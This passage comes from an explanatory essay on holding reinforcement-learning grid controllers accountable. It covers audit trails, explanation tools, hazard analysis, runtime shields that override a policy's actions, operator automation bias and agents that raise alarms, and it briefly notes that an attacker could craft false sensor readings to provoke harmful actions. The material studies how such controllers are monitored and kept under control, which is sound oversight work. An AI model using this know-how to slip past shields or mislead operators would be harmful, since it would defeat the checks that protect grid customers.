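Each rank runs from 0 to 1. Suppose film A has a rating rank of 0.95 and a popularity rank of 0.2, while film B has 0.9 for both. A scores 0.875 and B scores 0.9, so B comes first. Before version 4.0 of the site, popularity did not count, so A would have come first. The report records this change and explains that tests showed the blend improved users' satisfaction. An energy regulator would likewise want to know about any change to a penalty for voltage violations and the reason for it.

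The log for MovieLens covers 1997 to 2015, so it is largely a history written afterwards, and the entry for performance standards is "N/A". A utility would have to fill in that entry because it must meet legal voltage limits. For BlenderBot 3, the team worked with Meta's designers, and the exercise raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and what output would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline. The four cases show that people can complete the form for very different systems, but a chatbot and a film site cannot show whether a regulator could use a completed form to question a utility.

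The team keeps its reports in a public repository and invites others to contribute. In Europe, the AI Act may do more to spread the practice, since the technical documentation it requires for safety components will contain some of the same information.

### Receipts and signatures

In the white paper that introduced the idea, Gilbert and colleagues describe the reports as "design receipts" that people could use in court. A report that lists the alternatives the designers rejected and the risks they expected from each would make it much easier for a claimant to show that a harm was foreseeable.

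Companies would also have a reason to write less. If a vendor records that it tried a penalty of 7 and chose 5 to save energy, a claimant could use that record against it. The vendor's lawyers may prefer a sentence about "balancing efficiency and quality of supply". A regulator could limit this by requiring numbers in certain entries. Courts can also hold silence against a company, as the EU's new product liability rules provide when a defendant withholds evidence.

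Gilbert and colleagues also want designers of safety-critical algorithms to become more like civil engineers, whose credentials public authorities certify. In the long term, they want RL systems to be certified for particular domains. For energy, they say designers should list alternative specifications and tell regulators how each would change customers' service.

Certification could make responsibility clearer, because a named professional would have to sign the design. Unlike a bridge, which stays as the engineer drew it, the controller changes every Sunday, when the vendor replaces its policy. The signature would therefore have to cover the reward, the tests that each new version must pass and the limits on what retraining may change.

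Exemptions can also undermine licensing. In September 2018 a gas company in Massachusetts replaced an old main but left the pressure-sensing lines on the old pipe. When pressure fell in the abandoned pipe, the regulators fed more gas into the live one, causing fires and explosions that killed one person. State law had exempted utilities from the rule that a licensed engineer must approve such plans, and federal investigators recommended ending the exemption. Licensing the designers of learning controllers would do little good if the companies with the most dangerous controllers were exempt.

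### What a sufficient audit trail holds

A practical test of an audit trail is whether an outsider can load the archived policy, give it the recorded observation and obtain the action in the log. An investigator also needs to know what happened to that action afterwards and how the policy came into service.

| Record | What it should hold | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Every input as the policy received it, with times, and any missing or substituted values | What information the policy had |
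| Proposed action | The policy's output before any check, and the random seed if it chooses partly by chance | What the policy would have done alone |
| Shield result | The predicted voltages and flows, the limits in force and any replacement action | Whether a check intervened, and why |
| Override | What the operator's display showed, what the operator did and when | Whether the operator had grounds and time to act |
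| Action carried out | The command sent, the account that sent it and the equipment's confirmation | What reached the grid |
| Policy version | The network's weights, the software, and a list matching each input to a piece of equipment | Which rule was running |
| Reward version | Terms, weights, discount factor, length of a step, the code that computed them and the reasons for changes | What the training optimised |
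| Release | Training data, simulator version, test results, rejected versions and the approver's name | Who accepted the version, and on what evidence |

Nasdaq's duty to keep each version of its model covers part of one row of the table. The list of inputs would reveal a mix-up like the one at Knight Capital, and the reward code would reveal errors like those in the electric-car simulator.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. Suppose the voltage controller receives 2,500 readings every five minutes, at eight bytes each. A year of readings takes about 2.1 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A policy with 50,000 weights takes about 0.2 megabytes, so a hundred versions need only 20 megabytes. Nasdaq's controller makes far more decisions, but recording all 142 inputs for each would still take only about 5.5 gigabytes a day. Protecting the archive and keeping old simulators in working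 order cost more than storage.

A utility could also prove that it had not altered the archive, without handing it over. Every Sunday, it would send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each policy file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. If the regulator later demanded a file, it could recompute the hash and confirm that it had received the version that was running.

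*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) uses "traceability" for the match between a product and its requirements, and "auditability" for its match with objectives and standards. A controller could satisfy both definitions on delivery and still keep no record of its later actions, so a supplier's claim of "traceability" does not guarantee that such a record exists.

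### Whether explanations can be trusted

A complete record shows what a policy did, but the policy's weights do not explain why. Researchers have built tools intended to explain its actions. The explanations can be persuasive without being faithful or useful. A faithful explanation correctly describes what made the policy act, and a useful one helps a reviewer predict the policy's behaviour or notice a mistake.

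Saliency maps are a common tool for highlighting the inputs that seem to have influenced a decision most. Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen tested them in 2020 on agents that play Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, a bright patch around a gap suggests that the agent has learned to aim for gaps. When the researchers moved the gap, the highlighting did not follow it consistently. They concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but do not confirm them. An investigator who saw a highlighted bus voltage would therefore still have to change that voltage and rerun the policy to test whether it affected the decision.

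Another method splits the expected future reward into its terms. In the earlier choice between two actions, with a penalty of 5, action A would score −40 for losses and 0 for violations, while action B would score −34 and −5. A reviewer could see that the policy preferred B by one point and that this preference depended on the size of the penalty. Designers have to plan for this before training, because an ordinary value network learns only the total.

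In 2019, Andrew Anderson and colleagues compared saliency maps and reward bars in a study of 124 people who were not AI experts and who watched an RL agent play a simple strategy game. Only the people who saw both together understood the agent significantly better than those who saw no explanation. A grid inspector would know much more about the subject than these participants, but would face a much more complicated system.

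Explanations can also make people worse at spotting errors. Gilbert and colleagues cite research on antidepressant prescribing in which doctors were more likely to accept an incorrect recommendation when it came with a paragraph of reasoning. A control-room operator might respond the same way to a confident sentence about why a set point should rise.

Rerunning the archived policy with one input changed avoids the problem of faithfulness, because the answer comes from the policy itself. But raising one voltage and leaving neighbouring voltages unchanged may produce a physically impossible grid state, and the policy's reaction to it may mean little. The investigator should instead change a cause, such as the output of a solar plant, and use a power-flow program to compute the other values.

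### Hazard analysis

Audit trails and explanations mostly help after an accident, while hazard analysis is meant to identify possible accidents before they happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control and not only as chains of broken parts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, diagram the system's controls and feedback, and examine how each control action could lead to a loss.

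The method assumes that analysts can examine individual control actions and their causes, which is hard to do with a neural network. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapt it in a study that the US Army funded. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Define the losses, the hazardous states that lead to them and the limits the system must respect.
2. Divide the task into phases, so that testers can examine one at a time while leaving the policy whole.
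3. Train the policy and measure its performance in each phase.
4. List the unsafe actions: failing to act, acting when no action is needed, acting too early or too late, and acting too strongly, too weakly or for the wrong length of time.
5. Disturb the simulation step by step, with noisy sensors, slow equipment or bad weather, and record where the policy fails.
6. Set the conditions in which the policy may operate, and change the training or the reward to fix the weaknesses. Then repeat the analysis.

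One proposed remedy was tested on a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest. The policy trained for 20 million steps, and the published results focus on how well the drone avoided trees.

| Wind (metres per second) | Success in avoiding a tree (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2.25 | 100 |
| 4.5 | 95 |
| 9 | 55 |
| 18 | 40 |

Tests with one tree and no wind would have given the drone a perfect score, even though it sometimes flew closer to the tree than the 25-centimetre minimum without hitting it. With three trees and no wind, its success rate fell to 90 per cent.

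Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those in training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion is too strong for so few runs. All 20 runs in still air succeeded, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. If the test at 4.5 metres per second also had 20 runs, its one failure is compatible with a true rate above 20 per cent. The team then added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results of the retraining for a later paper. The trial therefore shows that the method can find weaknesses, but does not show whether it removes them.

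This method might have caught the Wednesday accident. An analyst would list damaged appliances as a loss and high voltage as a hazard, then test the policy with lines out of service and strong sun. On a grid with 3,400 lines, testing each single-line outage at ten levels of solar output takes 34,000 simulations. At one second each, they would take about nine and a half hours, so the vendor could run them after every weekly retraining. Testing every pair of outages would take nearly two years on the same computer, so someone would have to choose which pairs to test.

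People's time is a larger burden. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes three analysts, two of them RL experts, who met regularly from February to August 2023 to complete two STPA analyses of RL, including one of an RL insulin controller. That controller was still at the research stage, so they did not have to deal with working conditions in a hospital. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) found it unclear how effective existing adaptations of STPA were and how generally they applied. Their own version also covers hazards in the development process, which suits learning controllers.

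Hazard analysis helps with undisclosed reward design because analysts must list the losses that the reward is supposed to prevent, which makes a missing reward term easier to notice. It also leaves a useful record of what the company knew. However, it does not assign responsibility for acting on the findings, so a utility could commission an excellent analysis and still not act on it.

### Runtime shields

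A runtime shield is meant to work even if the policy is bad. Malik tested one in April 2026 on simulated grids. At each step, the policy proposed an action and the shield simulated the grid one step ahead. If the most heavily loaded line would exceed its limit, the shield replaced the action with a cautious one, which in the software was to do nothing. The policies could choose only between doing nothing and disconnecting a single line.

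The hardest test on the small 14-bus grid began with a forced line outage. Each run could last 200 steps, or just under 17 hours if a step is five minutes. A loading of 1.00 means a line is at its thermal limit. The third version added a hierarchy, in which the policy makes broad choices about the grid's layout and a lower layer checks and carries them out.

| Controller after a line outage | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions rejected per run |
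|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | – |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield roughly tripled survival, but peak loading still averaged 14 per cent above the limit that the shield was supposed to enforce. A shield can refuse a harmful action, but a line may still overload after an outage, and doing nothing will not relieve it. The second row of the table contradicts Malik's description of safety as a "runtime invariant", meaning that it holds whatever the policy does.

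The shield made little difference on a 118-bus grid that none of the policies had been trained on. All four versions survived the full 200 steps, including the plain policy with no shield. Peak loading was 0.88 for the plain policy, 0.87 for the two-level policy with a shield, and 0.91 for the shield without a trained policy. The plain policy's good result contradicts the paper's conclusion that such policies are insufficient for safety-critical grids.

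The paper also warrants caution because it describes two different responses to a rejected action and still contains drafting instructions about missing charts. In addition, the shield looked ahead using the simulator's own model of the grid. A real control room would have a less accurate model, and looking only one step ahead would miss an overload that builds up gradually.

This shield checks the load on lines but not the voltage at customers' homes, so it would have allowed Wednesday's set points. Like any shield, it enforces only written limits and does not check the reward, so one street could get the worst permitted voltage every day without the shield rejecting anything.

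Shield logs can still help with accountability. In the outage test, the shield rejected an action about once every seven steps with the ordinary policy and once every 800 with the two-level policy. The first figure would show an inspector, long before an accident, that the policy was relying on the shield to correct it. A sudden rise in rejections after an update would be a good reason to restore the previous version. The company also has to record who set the shield's limits, because those people made a decision about risk too.

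### Operators and automated advice

Many companies rely on a person to catch what the software misses. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested RL-based advice in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The paper reports 47 participants, but its two groups (23 without AI and 25 with it) add up to 48. Each participant handled three scenarios, the last of which produced a flood of alarms.

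The advice came from two programs. One used experts' knowledge of the plant to detect the fault and select a procedure. The other, a policy trained by RL, recommended an exact control value. Its reward was the negative of the distance between the plant's readings and their targets.

People with the AI reacted sooner, followed the operating procedures more accurately and reported a lower workload. However, they were less aware of what was happening in the plant, although awareness increased according to the abstract. They opened fewer of the screens that show the plant's equipment, and eye tracking showed that they concentrated more on the AI's suggestion than on the written procedure. The two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant. In the flood of alarms, the group with the AI struggled both to recover the plant and to follow the advice precisely.

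This is worrying because a supervisor needs awareness of the plant to judge whether the advice is sound. But the experiment could not show whether people catch bad advice. The researchers treated the RL suggestions as optimal and counted departures from them as errors, so an operator who rightly rejected a suggestion would have scored worse.

A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick did include bad advice. Students performed a simulated flying task, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and instruments they knew to be accurate. The result is a clear example of automation bias, though the students were not certified grid operators.

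Short experiments may underestimate this effect, because a person who uses an adviser three times in an afternoon has had little time to grow complacent. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly, and the studies it reviews include the one by Abbas and colleagues. Larger samples would also help. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), from the same research project, had 92 participants and separated the effect of AI advice from that of better alarms and on-screen procedures. Most of them were chemical engineering students, with an average age of 25, so it is still unclear how experienced staff would behave.

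### Agents that have to raise the alarm

If people cannot check every action, a controller could warn them when it is likely to fail. The organisers of the power network contests tried this in 2021, using an idea from Antoine Marot and colleagues. As Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it, an agent should send an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its actions, so that the operator stays aware of events. Alarms used up a limited attention budget, so an agent could not send them all the time.

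The alarms were a sensible addition to a contest that otherwise measured how well agents ran the grid. But no operator received them, so the contest tested agents' ability to predict trouble without testing whether people could do anything about it.

False alarms are the main difficulty with warning systems. Suppose a controller makes 100,000 decisions in about a year, and ten of them would lead to trouble. The warning system catches nine of the ten and gives a false alarm on only 1 per cent of the sound decisions. The operator then receives nine real warnings and about 1,000 false ones. Because more than 99 per cent of the warnings are false, the operator will soon give them less attention, and an investigator may later blame the operator for ignoring a real one.

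### AI4REALNET

The European project AI4REALNET develops AI for grids, railways and air traffic control. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT. The project's coordinator, Bessa (2026), states in the presentation *AINETUS* that "humans remain accountable", while AI turns large amounts of data into quick recommendations.

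Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out the project's three levels of control. At the first, AI offers information and options, and a person carries out every action. At the second, people and AI both make decisions and act, and each learns from the other. At the third, AI performs whole tasks alone, but a person assigns them and can take back detailed control if something fails. The framework also includes a regulatory officer who checks decisions against agreed measures. These checks could work for a plan made the day before, but would hardly be workable for a new set point every five minutes.

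Leyli-abadi and colleagues' most practical example is GridOptions, a tool in use in a grid operator's control room. It offers several plans for preventing overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Operators compare the plans instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer, which should make them less likely to follow a bad one. GridOptions uses an optimisation method, not RL, and it is still a separate tool with a simple display. The researchers say it still needs measures of its own uncertainty and a full risk assessment.

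Results for the year to September 2025 appear in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, a summary on the EU's research portal. The team improved a separate simulator for each of the three sectors and linked AI agents to a common operator display:

- For grids, it produced RL agents that divide a large network into smaller problems, and better predictions of when an agent will fail.
- For railways, it built similar RL agents.
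- For air traffic, it developed a method that lets controllers guide the software as it redraws sectors of airspace.

The team also defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, some with simulated cyberattacks. The measures cover operators' workload and trust as well as technical performance. The CORDIS summary includes no results from trials with operators, so the project had by then built good equipment for testing human supervision but had not shown that supervision works. Bessa planned to combine the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and make the last software release in March 2027.

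Railway researchers have done more to test several jobs together. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) covers trains that drive themselves between stations with a driver still in the cab. It combines task analysis and a passenger survey with a simulation involving several roles, and assesses traffic controllers as well as drivers. The automation need not use RL, but the study design would suit a grid. On Wednesday, the warning that mattered had to pass between the utility's maintenance planners and the vendor, which a trial with a single operator at a desk would not have tested.

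### A person with seconds to decide

Whether an operator can fairly be held responsible depends on what that person could know and do in the time available. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant that produces a ranked list of switching actions in less than a second and leaves the choice to the operator, who can test each option in a power-flow simulation. Suppose the list has five options and each takes 20 seconds to simulate and read. An operator with ten seconds to decide could not test even one, and testing all five would take 100 seconds. That fits within a five-minute cycle, but doing it every cycle would take up two hours and 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

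With so little time, the operator does not have the control that Matthias requires for responsibility. Approval means only that the operator saw no obvious reason to refuse. It would be unfair to blame the operator for a bad set point, and a company that did so would be using its operator as a moral crumple zone.

A few seconds can be enough for a simpler duty, such as pressing a stop button when a clear alarm sounds. The operator must be trained, stopping must be safe, and the operator must be sure they have the authority to do it, which some at Yokkaichi were not. Even a stop button would probably have been useless in the last half-minute of the Iberian blackout. The company can fairly ask an operator to explain why they ignored a clear alarm, but the company must explain the controller's choice, the display and the number of seconds it allowed.

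A company can test whether its operators check a controller's recommendations before approving them. Airport X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons into scans to check that screeners are paying attention. A utility could similarly add wrong recommendations to its training simulator, then shorten the time allowed until operators stop catching them. If operators catch nine in ten with two minutes to decide but only one in ten with ten seconds, the company knows that approval within ten seconds is a formality. The AI Act's oversight duties would be more effective if regulators asked companies for the time limit at which operators stop catching errors.

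### Secrecy, security and cost

Trade secrecy and security are the usual objections to disclosure. A supplier may have spent years tuning a reward function that a rival could easily copy once it was published. An attacker with a copy of the policy could search for false sensor readings that would cause a harmful action. Disclosure could also expose customers' data, which can be sensitive.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they are weak reasons to withhold information from a regulator. Regulators already handle such secrets. The US energy regulator, FERC, has rules for confidential information about critical energy infrastructure, and the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. A utility could publish the controller's aims and how it ranks different customers, give the exact weights to the regulator in confidence, and keep the policy files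 in its own archive while depositing their hashes. It could also require its supplier to leave a copy of the reward code with a neutral third party, so that the code survives if the supplier goes out of business.

Sharing secrets with a regulator carries some risk, because government computers get hacked too. A regulator that collected every policy from every utility would be an attractive target for hackers. This is an argument for leaving the files with the companies until an investigation requires them, as long as the companies cannot change or delete them.

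Staff time is harder to save. A small utility may not employ anyone who can question a supplier's reward function or carry out a hazard analysis, and the regulator may not either. Bessa describes control room operators who already work across many screens and applications, and each new explanation, alarm or request for approval adds to the demands on their attention. Keeping logs and policy versions adds almost nothing to those demands, so a company with little money could reasonably start there.
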